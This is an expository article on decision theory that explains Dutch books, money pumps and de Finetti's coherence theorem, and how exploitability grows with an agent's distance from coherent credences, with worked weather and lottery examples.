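# Approximate and ideal rationality: when bounded agents fall into dominated strategies

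## What are ideal rationality, bounded rationality and dominated strategies?

In decision theory, an ideally rational agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected value given its own beliefs and preferences. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use this agent as a standard for judging real ones. Part of its appeal comes from theorems, with roots in the 1920s and 1930s, showing that no bets or trades it willingly accepts can guarantee it a loss. No person or machine meets the standard, because doing so takes unlimited computation. Bounded rationality is the study of agents with limited time, memory or computing power, and it leaves open how well an agent that only approximates the ideal is protected from certain loss.

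### The ideal agent

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew, 2020) introduces the notion with the example of someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% confident that a lottery ticket will win. Credences are coherent when they satisfy the laws of probability, which require that no credence is below 0, that a proposition that must be true gets 1, and that the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Suppose a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella to work has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. Her credences are coherent because rain and no rain exclude each other, one of them must happen, and 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1.

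To choose, she also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is to her. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities weighted by her credences. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so she carries it. She doesn't need to have these numbers in her head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility whenever its preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists these as ordering (the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are transitive), a continuity condition, and independence (mixing two gambles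 with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them).

Before leaving, she looks out of the window and sees clouds. Suppose her credence was 0.24 in clouds followed by rain and 0.16 in clouds without rain, so 0.40 in clouds overall. Conditioning means that her new credence in rain is her earlier credence in rain given clouds, which is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. If the sky had been clear, her credence in rain would have been 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1, and leaving the umbrella at home would have had the higher expected utility, 9.0 against 7.8.

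### Dominated choices, one at a time and in combination

One option strictly dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world. It weakly dominates the other when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If the woman rents an umbrella at the station with an identical one in her bag, she chooses a strictly dominated option, because she loses the fee whether or not it rains. A sound umbrella only weakly dominates one with a hole in it, since the two serve equally well on a dry day. No coherent credences could make a strictly dominated option the best choice, so decision theorists treat choosing one as a clearer sign of trouble than ordinary bad luck or bad judgement. "Dominated strategy", without qualification, will mean the strict kind.

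Few people choose a dominated option when the better one is next to it, but a combination of choices can lead them to one. Suppose the woman is careless. When she sees the clouds, she correctly raises her credence in rain to 0.6, but she lowers her credence in no rain only from 0.7 to 0.6. If a bet returns 1 when a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, an agent with credence 0.6 in that proposition values the bet at 0.60. An opponent (whoever designs the bets or trades) sells her one such bet on rain and one on no rain.

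| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both bets | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

She has paid 1.20 for two bets that together return exactly 1. Refusing both bets strictly dominates buying both, although refusing does not dominate either bet taken alone, since each could win her 0.40. The two bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money in every outcome. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) uses the name "Domination Thesis" for the further claim that credences are irrational if they mandate such a dominated series of choices.

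The fault can be harder to spot than two probabilities with the wrong sum. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will therefore buy a £100 bet that she is both for £50 and sell a £100 bet that she is an astrophysicist for £40, which leaves him £10 down. If Sarah is both, the payouts cancel, and if she is not an astrophysicist, neither bet pays, so he loses £10 in either case. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he owes another £100 and loses £110 in total.

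A money pump exploits preferences the way a Dutch book exploits credences. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a job applicant in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She chooses the more prestigious post unless the difference in pay is large, in which case she chooses the higher salary. Starting from the full professorship, she pays the dean $20 to move to the assistant post, $20 to move to the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, so keeping that contract dominates the trades she made.

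An applicant who looks ahead can decline the second of these trades, so the same work describes a version in which she loses money even if she looks ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a small fee, payable at once. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She can predict that she would accept the assistant post at the last offer. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. This means that at the first offer she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less the fee. She prefers the latter, so she pays for a post she already held, despite knowing the full set-up.

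### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The usual source for the result is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). In its modern form, the result is that if an agent's betting prices violate the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees the agent a loss.

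For each law of probability, the proof constructs bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who breaks it. Someone with credence 0.9 in a proposition that must be true will sell a bet on it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. Someone with a negative price for a bet will pay another person to take it, though it can never bring her any money. If her credences in two incompatible propositions add up to more than her credence that one or the other is true, an opponent sells her the two separate bets and buys the combined one from her. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and she loses the difference in price. If her credences add up to less, the opponent buys the two separate bets from her and sells her the combined one.

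This direction proves that incoherent agents are exposed to a sure loss, but it leaves open whether coherent agents are exposed too. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek calls this a gaping loophole. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, closes it by showing that no Dutch book exists at prices that obey the laws of probability. By a coherent agent's own credences, each bet at her price has an expected value of zero, so any finite package of these bets does too, because its expected value is the sum of theirs. A package that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so no such package exists.

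This protection covers only a finite number of bets at the prices an agent has at one time. An agent who is coherent on Monday and coherent on Tuesday can still lose for certain between the two. Suppose the woman starts with the same coherent credences but plans to move her credence in rain to 0.5 if she sees clouds, instead of the 0.6 that conditioning requires. Following a strategy devised by the philosopher David Lewis, the opponent sells her three bets before she looks out: one that returns 1 if there are clouds and rain, for 0.24; one that returns 0.60 if the sky is clear, for 0.36; and one that returns 0.10 if there are clouds, for 0.04. She pays 0.64 in total. If the sky is clear, she gets 0.60 back. If there are clouds, she gets 0.10, and the opponent then buys from her, at her new price of 0.50, a bet on rain that cancels the first one. Either way she loses 0.04. Brian Skyrms proved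 the converse, that agents who condition escape such strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that the opponent's scheme works only if the agent has settled on her deviant rule in advance, and that conditioning protects her only if the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap.

The guarantee also does not cover weak dominance. After conditioning on clouds, the woman has credence 1 in them, so she would pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if there were clouds, and at best she breaks even. Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book. Even an ideal agent is vulnerable to them, though she can reply that she is certain the losing outcome will not occur.

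### Open to a sure loss, exploited, or simply wrong

An agent is open to a sure loss if their credences or preferences would lead them to accept some set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. They actually lose money only if an opponent is there, wants the money and finds the right bets, and Hájek observes that most people rightly believe there are no such opponents in their neighbourhood. A kindly opponent might instead take the other side of each bet, paying the careless woman 1.20 for bets that cost her only 1 to settle, which leaves her 0.20 better off for certain. She can also refuse to bet, or notice that two offers together would lose her money.

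Some Dutch books also require many bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes an agent with credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. The credences add up to slightly less than 1, so a Dutch book exists, but it needs all 1,000 bets because the agent comes out ahead if the bet on the true proposition is left out. If each credence has a 99% chance of leading the agent to accept the matching bet, independently of the others, the chance that the agent accepts all 1,000 bets is 0.99 to the power 1,000, about 1 in 23,000.

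Because of these difficulties, many philosophers follow Ramsey and treat a Dutch book as a symptom of a flaw in the agent's evaluations. The careless woman values a pair of bets at 1.20 when it is equivalent to 1 in cash, and this flaw is there whether or not she ever bets. On this view the size of the loss hardly matters, but it matters a good deal for an agent that cannot avoid some incoherence. For such an agent, the literal reading, with real opponents and real sums, is more useful.

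Losing in expectation is a different problem, and coherence does not prevent it. Suppose a newcomer moves to a town where it rains nine days in ten. Every morning he has credence 0.9 in a dry day and 0.1 in rain, and he regards past weather as no guide to future weather, so conditioning on the record never changes them. His credences are coherent, but he will pay 0.90 each day for a bet that returns 1 if it stays dry. Over a hundred days he can expect to pay 90 and get back about 10, so his expected loss is about 80, four times the 20 the careless woman would lose by buying her losing pair every day. He has not been Dutch-booked, since he might win on any given day and a hundred dry days in a row are possible. Hájek makes the same point with a starker example, that a sure loss of a penny is a better choice than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

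### Bounded rationality

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have. The gap between the two is very wide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who calculated that checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of assigning true and false to them.) Coherent credences require at least that much logic, and the general difficulty of computing them becomes important once the opponent's powers are limited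 too.

An agent that cannot reach the ideal may try to approximate its outputs, with credences close to coherent ones and choices close to those that maximise expected utility. For choices, Simon suggested a different approach, which he called satisficing. Someone looking for a flat could in principle list every one on the market, estimate the chance of getting each, and maximise expected utility. A satisficer instead sets a level that counts as good enough and takes the first flat that reaches it. On a common interpretation, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Simon offered this as the standard of rationality itself rather than as a second best: a rational agent is one that uses a good procedure among those it has the resources to carry out. The searcher who stops may miss a cheaper, larger and quieter flat next door, but that does not make stopping a dominated strategy, because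 looking further would have taken time and might have turned up nothing.

The two conceptions can require very different credences. The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 about a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The ideal agent has credence 1 in the correct digit, since it follows from things she already knows. A person who gives each of the ten digits credence 0.1 is far from this ideal, but if working out the digit costs more than the prize, that may be the best she can do. Only an opponent who has done the calculation can be certain of profiting from her, by buying a bet on the true digit for 0.10 and collecting 1. By contrast, anyone who can add could exploit the careless woman, whose numbers were off by 0.2 in total.

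De Finetti's theorem classes an agent as coherent or incoherent, regardless of degree. An agent with credences of 0.501 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent, as is one with 0.9 in each, and a Dutch book exists against both. Comparing them requires a measure of how incoherent each is and a measure of its exploitability, the largest guaranteed loss that an opponent can force on it per unit staked. Since every real agent falls short of ideal rationality somewhere, it needs to know whether being nearly rational keeps its exploitability low.

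## How much can be taken from an agent whose beliefs are nearly coherent?

An opponent who doubles every bet in a Dutch book doubles the agent's loss, so the loss alone cannot measure how incoherent the agent is. The woman with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain lost 0.20 on bets that each returned 1. On bets that each returned 1,000 she would have lost 200, and so would an agent with credences of 0.501 and 0.5 on bets that each returned 200,000. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, point out that every incoherent agent faces an unlimited sure loss if nothing limits the stakes. To compare how incoherent two agents are, one has to divide each agent's loss by the size of the bets.

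### Measuring the loss against the size of the bets

There are several ways to measure the size of a bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided the sure loss by an escrow, the amount one side must set aside to cover its largest possible loss. If the woman pays 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, her escrow is 0.60 and her opponent's is 0.40. Their 2002 paper, *Measures of incoherence*, added a neutral measure, the stake, which here is the 1 that the bet returns. For any credence between 0 and 1, the stake is the sum of the two escrows.

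A Dutch book contains several bets, so their sizes have to be combined too. Schervish and colleagues let the total depend only on the sizes of the individual bets, without offsetting possible gains on one against losses on another. Offsetting the bets on rain and no rain would already give the sure loss of 0.20, which is the quantity being measured. They also required, among other conditions, that doubling every bet doubles the total, that enlarging a bet never reduces the total, and that the total never exceeds the sum of the individual sizes. Under these conditions, the largest possible total is that sum, and the smallest is the size of the largest single bet.

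Suppose the opponent sells the careless woman a bet with stake *a* on rain and another with stake *b* on no rain. She loses 0.6*b* − 0.4*a* if it rains and 0.6*a* − 0.4*b* if it stays dry. Both losses are positive only if the larger stake is less than 1.5 times the smaller. Her guaranteed loss is the lower of the two, 0.6 times the smaller stake minus 0.4 times the larger. Relative to the size of the bets, this is greatest when the stakes are equal. With two stakes of 1 she loses 0.20, which is 0.1 of the summed stakes and 0.2 of the largest. The same calculation with escrows gives the other rows of the table.

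| Size of each bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Woman's escrow | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Opponent's escrow | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The escrow measures are easy to interpret because they give the loss as a share of money that somebody has put down, but they work poorly in extreme cases. Someone who pays 0.01 for a bet on an impossible proposition loses everything she put down, as does someone who pays 0.90, so both score the maximum of 1 on the measure based on the agent's escrow. The opponent risks nothing in either case, so a measure based on the opponent's escrow has no upper limit. Dividing the loss by the stake instead gives 0.01 and 0.90. Schervish and colleagues thought that the neutral measures might have better mathematical properties, but they had found no operational meaning for them and continued to use all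 six measures. "Exploitability" without qualification means the loss divided by the sum of the stakes.

All these measures assume that the opponent picks the most damaging bets, which may mean leaving some out. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Bets on all three cost her 1.60 and return 1, so she loses 0.60 on a total stake of 3, or 0.2 per unit staked. If the opponent drops the bet on the unlikely outcome, the other two cost 1.50 and return at most 1, so she loses at least 0.50 on a stake of 2, or 0.25 per unit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, worked out which bets an opponent should choose to get the highest return on their own escrow. If the agent's credences add up to more than 1, the opponent sells her equal bets on the outcomes with the highest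 credences, leaving out any whose credence is too low to raise the return. If they add up to less than 1, the opponent buys equal bets on every outcome from her.

### Why exploitability equals distance from coherence

An agent's exploitability equals the distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. For the careless woman, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which change each of hers by 0.1. Joachim was 60% confident that Sarah was an astrophysicist and an activist but only 30% confident that she was an astrophysicist. He becomes coherent if he moves both credences to 0.45, a change of 0.15. If an opponent sells him a bet on the first claim at 0.60 and buys one on the second from him at 0.30, he loses at least 0.30 on a total stake of 2, which is also 0.15 per unit staked.

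Schervish and colleagues supplied the measure of loss. De Bona and Finger proved that it equals the distance, and noted that Robert Nau had reported similar results in 1981. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) gives a shorter proof of the equality, which it presents as a known result. The argument below follows that proof but treats the easier half separately.

Suppose the agent has credences *c*₁ to *cₙ* in *n* propositions. In each possible world *w*, let *wᵢ* be 1 if proposition *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The opponent chooses stakes *x*₁ to *xₙ*, positive for a bet sold to the agent and negative for a bet bought from her, and their sizes, ignoring signs, add up to 1. On each bet she loses *xᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *wᵢ*), so her total loss in world *w* is

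*x*₁(*c*₁ − *w*₁) + … + *xₙ*(*cₙ* − *wₙ*).

The easier half is that no opponent can guarantee more than the distance. Let *p* be the nearest coherent credences and *d* the distance, which is the largest gap between any *cᵢ* and *pᵢ*. Coherent credences are averages of the possible worlds, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. If we average the agent's loss with the same weights, each *wᵢ* becomes *pᵢ*, and the average loss is *x*₁(*c*₁ − *p*₁) + … + *xₙ*(*cₙ* − *pₙ*). No gap is larger than *d* and the stakes add up to 1, so this average is at most *d*. The amount she is guaranteed to lose in every world cannot be larger than her average loss, so it is also at most *d*.

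It remains to show that some book takes *d*. Imagine a game in which the opponent chooses the stakes and a rival chooses coherent credences *p* to minimize the average loss described above. Suppose the rival has to choose first. The opponent then puts the whole stake on the proposition with the largest gap between *cᵢ* and *pᵢ*, and wins that gap. The rival foresees this and chooses the *p* that minimizes the largest gap, so the opponent wins *d*.

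Suppose the opponent has to choose the stakes first. The rival can do no better than put all the probability on the world where those stakes win least, because an average over worlds is never lower than its lowest term. The opponent's winnings are then the agent's guaranteed loss. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the order of play makes no difference here, because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. The largest loss that the opponent can guarantee is therefore *d*.

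De Bona and Finger reach the same result through linear programming, the mathematics of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. One program finds the stakes that maximise the guaranteed loss, and another finds the probabilities that minimise the largest gap. The programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the strong duality theorem. Solving both gives the most damaging book and the smallest repair that would have prevented it.

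The result implies that if each of an agent's credences is within 0.01 of some coherent set, no opponent can be certain of taking more than 1% of the total stake, whichever propositions they bet on and however they combine the bets. This holds even if she doesn't know what the coherent set is. The agent with credences of 0.501 and 0.5 is 0.0005 away from coherence, while the agent with 0.9 in each is 0.4 away and so 800 times as exploitable.

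### When many small errors add up

The guarantee is per unit staked, and the total stake can be very large. Suppose an agent faces a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and her credence that each ticket will win is 0.002 instead of 0.001. Her credences add up to 2, while coherent ones must add up to 1, so every coherent set differs from hers by at least 0.001 on some ticket. Lowering each credence by 0.001 achieves that minimum. Her exploitability is therefore 0.001, a hundredth of the careless woman's.

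An opponent now sells her a bet on every ticket, each returning 1 if the ticket wins. She pays 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 and gets back exactly 1, so she loses 1. This is consistent with the theorem because the total stake is 1,000, and her loss is a thousandth of that. But the total stake counts all 1,000 payouts, and only one of them can ever fall due. Measured against her own escrow of 2, her loss is 0.5. The careless woman lost 0.20 of the 1.20 she paid, about 0.17, so by this measure the agent whose credences are all almost right is three times as exploitable as the careless woman.

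The two measures are sensitive to different kinds of error. De Bona and Finger show that when credences serve as buying prices, the agent's loss as a share of her escrow equals the smallest proportion by which she could cut all her prices to make them coherent. That proportion is a half for the lottery agent and a sixth for the careless woman. The lottery agent's is larger because an error of 0.001, though tiny next to a credence of 0.5, is as large as the correct credence in a single ticket.

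If the rules limit the size of each bet but not the number of bets, the loss is the sum of the errors rather than the largest error. De Bona and Finger prove this for bets with stakes of at most 1 each, taking the nearest coherent credences to be those with the smallest sum of changes. The errors add up because an opponent in the game above who has a separate allowance for every proposition can collect on all the gaps, not just the largest. The sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for the lottery agent. For the careless woman it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the same figure that Schervish and colleagues get when they divide by the largest stake.

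Capping the agent's total stake limits her sure loss to at most the cap times her largest error. If she never stakes more than 10 altogether, for example, the lottery can cost her at most 0.01 for certain. The cap must cover every bet she will ever make at these prices, because an opponent could otherwise use up one day's allowance and come back the next day. Limiting both the size and the number of bets also caps the total stake, but limiting only one of them does not.

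In the lottery, a limit on the number of bets can even protect the agent completely from a sure loss. Any 500 of her credences add up to 1, and an agent with only those credences would be coherent. To guarantee a profit, an opponent needs to sell her at least 501 bets, which cost her 1.002 and return at most 1. A limit on how much she stakes is much less useful, since she can still lose half of that amount.

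Requiring every bet to be the same size protects only some incoherent agents. De Bona and Finger give an example with four credences, which can be retold as a weather forecast. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 that it will rain in the morning, 0.3 that it will rain in the afternoon, 0.3 that it will rain in both, and 0.2 that it will rain in exactly one. If her credences were coherent, those for morning and afternoon would add up to twice the credence in both plus the credence in exactly one, but the first sum is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. An opponent can sell her two bets on both and one on exactly one, and buy from her one bet on the morning and one on the afternoon. She pays 0.8 and receives 0.6, and the payouts cancel whatever the weather, so she loses 0.20 on a total stake of 5, an exploitability of 0.04. This book requires twice as much on one proposition as on each of the others, and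 De Bona and Finger checked that no combination of equal bets guarantees a loss. Requiring equal bets does not protect the careless woman, because the book against her already uses them.

### Books that exploit a change of mind

So far the agent has offered all her prices at once. If she also revises her credences, she needs a way to do so when they start out slightly incoherent, and the 1999 paper by Schervish and colleagues offers some reassurance. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.2 in a clear sky, 0.3 in rain and 0.4 in dry but cloudy weather, which should add up to 1. An opponent can buy a bet on each, paying 1 if it wins, for 0.90 in total and be sure to collect 1, a return of 11%. The forecaster must then name a price for a bet on rain that is called off if the sky is clear. The usual formula for a conditional credence gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. Any price between 0.375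 and 0.5 leaves the opponent's best return at 11%, and whenever the credences add up to less than 1, the usual formula gives a price that does not raise the opponent's best return.

Bets placed on different days can also exploit an agent whose credences are coherent every day. One example is the woman who planned to move her credence in rain to 0.5 if she saw clouds, although conditioning required 0.6. Her credence in clouds was 0.4, and if the sky was clear she would correctly move to 0.1. Her expected future credence in rain was therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, while her current credence was 0.30. Lewis's strategy exploits this difference, and *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the strategy that needs only three trades.

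Before she looks out of the window, the opponent sells her a bet on rain for 0.30. The opponent also buys a contract from her for 0.26, under which she will pay an amount equal to her credence in rain after she looks. She considers 0.26 fair because it is what she expects to pay. After she looks, the opponent buys a bet on rain from her at her new price.

| | Clouds | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the bet on rain | −0.30 | −0.30 |
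| She sells the contract on her future credence | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| She settles that contract | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| She sells a bet on rain at her new price | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The bet she bought and the bet she sold at the end cancel whether or not it rains, so she has lost 0.04 for certain, which is the difference between her current credence and her expected future one. If the difference had the opposite sign, the opponent would make the same trades with bets on no rain.

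Reason and colleagues then ask what share of an agent's wealth such trades can take. They assume that the agent will trade any contract at what she considers its fair price, but that her wealth must always cover the most she might owe on the contracts she has sold. Contracts she has bought don't count towards this cover. Suppose she starts with wealth 1 and the opponent multiplies all the trades by a factor *a*. After the opening trades she has 1 − 0.04*a*, and at the end she might owe *a* on the bet she has just sold. So 1 − 0.04*a* must be at least *a*, which means *a* can be at most 1/1.04. At that size she loses 0.04/1.04, or 3.8% of her wealth.

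For predictions with more than two outcomes, the relevant gap is the total variation distance *D*, the largest difference between an event's current probability and its expected future probability. The opponent makes the three trades on the event with the largest difference, which takes *D*/(1 + *D*) of the agent's wealth.

To prove that no other trades can take more, let *L* be a loss that some set of trades guarantees, so the agent's final wealth is at most 1 − *L*. Let *f* be the net payoff, in each outcome, of the bets she made on the outcome before the evidence arrived. We average her final wealth using her current credences about the evidence and the predictions she will make once she has it. Her other trades add nothing to this average, because she made each of them at its average value. She paid for the early bets according to her current prediction, but their value in the average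 depends on her expected future prediction. Her average final wealth is therefore 1 minus the difference between these two valuations of *f*. Since her final wealth never exceeds 1 − *L*, the difference is at least *L*. It is also at most *D* times the spread of *f* (its highest value minus its lowest), so *L* is at most *D* times the spread.

The rule about cover limits the spread of *f*. Let *s* be the most she could owe on the early bets, so that *f* is never below −*s*. After the later trades, her wealth has to cover *s* as well as everything she might owe on those trades. However the later trades turn out, she has at least *s* before the early bets are settled and at least *s* + *f* afterwards. Her final wealth is at most 1 − *L*, so *f* is at most 1 − *L* − *s*, and its spread is at most 1 − *L*. Together, the two steps show that *L* is at most *D*(1 − *L*), so *L* is at most *D*/(1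 + *D*).

For *D* = 0.1, the maximum sure loss is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1% of wealth. If an opponent could take the maximum from the same gap ten times in a row, the agent would keep (1/1.1)¹⁰ of her wealth, or about 39%. With a gap of 0.01, she would lose about 1% each time, but 70 or so rounds would still take half her wealth. A small error in updating therefore slows her losses but doesn't limit their total, unless she corrects it or limits how often she trades on it. These are worst-case figures, since the opponent needs to know her updating rule in advance and find a new prediction with the same gap every time.

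Small errors can also accumulate within a single prediction. Suppose an agent now gives each of 1,000 outcomes a probability of 0.001, but her expected future prediction gives 0.0015 to half of them and 0.0005 to the rest. Each probability differs by only 0.0005. But the probability that one of the less favoured 500 occurs is 0.5 now, and its expected future value is 0.25, so *D* is 0.25 and the maximum sure loss is 20% of her wealth. She is safe only if her current and expected future probabilities agree closely on every combination of outcomes, because an opponent will look for the one where they differ most.

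Reason and colleagues wrote with machine-learning models in mind, few of which update by exact conditioning. The bound is hard to apply to such models because total variation distance is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates. They therefore measure a different distance, which can show that a model is at least somewhat exploitable but cannot show that it is safe. A result for one prediction and one kind of evidence also may not hold for others. Nor does the gap measure accuracy, since a model that conditions perfectly on a bad theory has a gap of zero, as did the newcomer who expected dry weather in a rainy town.

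### Fixed significance levels

Many scientists test hypotheses at the 5% level whether their data are noisy or precise, and this practice is incoherent in a similar way. A significance test rejects a default claim, the null hypothesis, if the data would be unlikely were it true. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. A researcher who does this need not have any credence in the hypothesis or offer any bets, so Schervish and colleagues start from the researcher's preference for one test over another.

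In their example, a quantity is either 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1, and the researcher takes one measurement with normally distributed error. A wrong conclusion carries a loss of 1 and a right one carries none. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 1. Compared with a 5% test, a 10% test raises the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis by 0.05 but lowers the probability of missing a true value of 1 by about 0.13. Preferring the 5% test therefore makes sense only if the researcher's credence in the null hypothesis is at least 0.72. Now suppose the standard deviation is 2. Compared with a 5% test, a 1% test lowers the probability of a false rejection by 0.04 but raises the probability of a miss by about 0.09. Preferring the 5% test now makes sense only if the researcher's credence in the null hypothesis is at most 0.70. The instrument's noise has no bearing on whether the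 hypothesis is true, so the two preferences conflict.

An opponent can exploit the conflict by offering to swap one test's chances of error for another's. The two swaps above guarantee that the researcher loses 0.024 of their escrow. Other swaps do more damage, because a 5% test is the best choice only at a credence of 0.759 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.668 when it is 2. The largest rate of loss that Schervish and colleagues find for a pair of swaps is the difference between these credences divided by 1 plus the difference, or 0.091/1.091 = 0.083. The bound for updating has the same form. In effect, the researcher buys a bet for 0.759 and sells the same bet for 0.668, putting down 0.759 for the purchase and 0.332 to cover the sale. Divided by the total stake of 2, the loss is about 0.046.

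The obvious reply is that scientists don't bet. Malinsky observes that this is partly why arguments from gambling have rarely persuaded researchers to give up fixed-level tests, and examines the attempt by Schervish and colleagues to answer the objection using principles that experimenters accept. Their method doesn't require researchers to state betting odds, but researchers must still accept each swap at a fixed rate and keep accepting swaps in combination. Someone who treats 5% as a convention for reporting results, rather than as a way to rank tests by expected loss, has no reason to do either.

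The result also depends on the hypotheses. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a quantity is exactly 0 and the alternative is that it has any other value, however large. Schervish and colleagues prove that no finite set of swaps then guarantees a loss for a researcher who uses the standard 5% test. If the true value is far enough from 0, that test almost never errs, so the researcher cannot lose much by exchanging another test for it. Other standard methods are incoherent but lose very little. For example, one rule for estimating a proportion minimises the worst expected error, but its estimates from samples of one and of four fit different prior beliefs. The best pair of swaps that Schervish and colleagues report against it takes 0.0011 per unit staked, though they had not searched every possible swap.

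## Does moving closer to coherence always leave an agent better off?

An agent who will never be coherent needs some reason to prefer being closer to coherence. Epistemologists such as Foley and Plantinga argued that an ideal nobody can reach is either irrelevant to real thinkers or implausible as a standard for them. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal still matters if it lets us say which of two imperfect agents comes closer, and he worked out a way to order incoherent credences by how coherent they are. He compared the ideal to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the specification gives the machinist a way to judge which parts are better and a reason to improve the lathe.

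The analogy works because a rounder part fits its machine better. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel looks for a similar benefit in credences. Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* explains Staffel's answer by distinguishing two kinds of goods. Some, like a dream job, bring no benefit to someone who only comes close to getting them. With others, like knowing a language, every improvement brings some benefit. Staffel argues that coherence is a good of the second kind, because an agent who moves towards it in the right way loses less to Dutch books and has more accurate credences.

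### What a step towards coherence gains

An incoherent agent can reduce her sure losses by moving all her credences the same fraction of the way towards any coherent set. Her exploitability then falls by at least that fraction. Moving the coherent credences nearest to her old ones the same fraction of the way towards the same target gives another coherent set, since a mixture of two coherent sets is coherent. Every gap between this set and her new credences is smaller than the corresponding old gap by that fraction.

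The careless woman with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain has an exploitability of 0.1. She can halve it by moving halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, which gives her 0.55 in each, or by moving halfway to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives her 0.75 in rain and 0.35 in no rain.

The two moves affect her accuracy differently. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better.

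| Credences in rain and no rain | Exploitability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.985 |

Only the move towards 0.5 and 0.5 improves her score whatever the weather. Her original credences are accuracy-dominated, meaning that a single alternative is more accurate in every possible world. James Joyce had shown that all incoherent credences are accuracy-dominated and that coherent ones are not. De Bona and Staffel added in 2017 that an agent who moves any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences becomes both less incoherent and more accurate in every world.

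Their result places four conditions on the measure of inaccuracy. It must be continuous, so that small changes in credence make small changes in the score, and additive, so that the total is the sum of the scores for individual propositions. It must be strictly proper, meaning that an agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. It must also be convex, so that a credence halfway between two others never scores worse than the average of their scores. "Nearest" refers to the distance that corresponds to the chosen measure, which for the Brier score is the sum of the squared changes.

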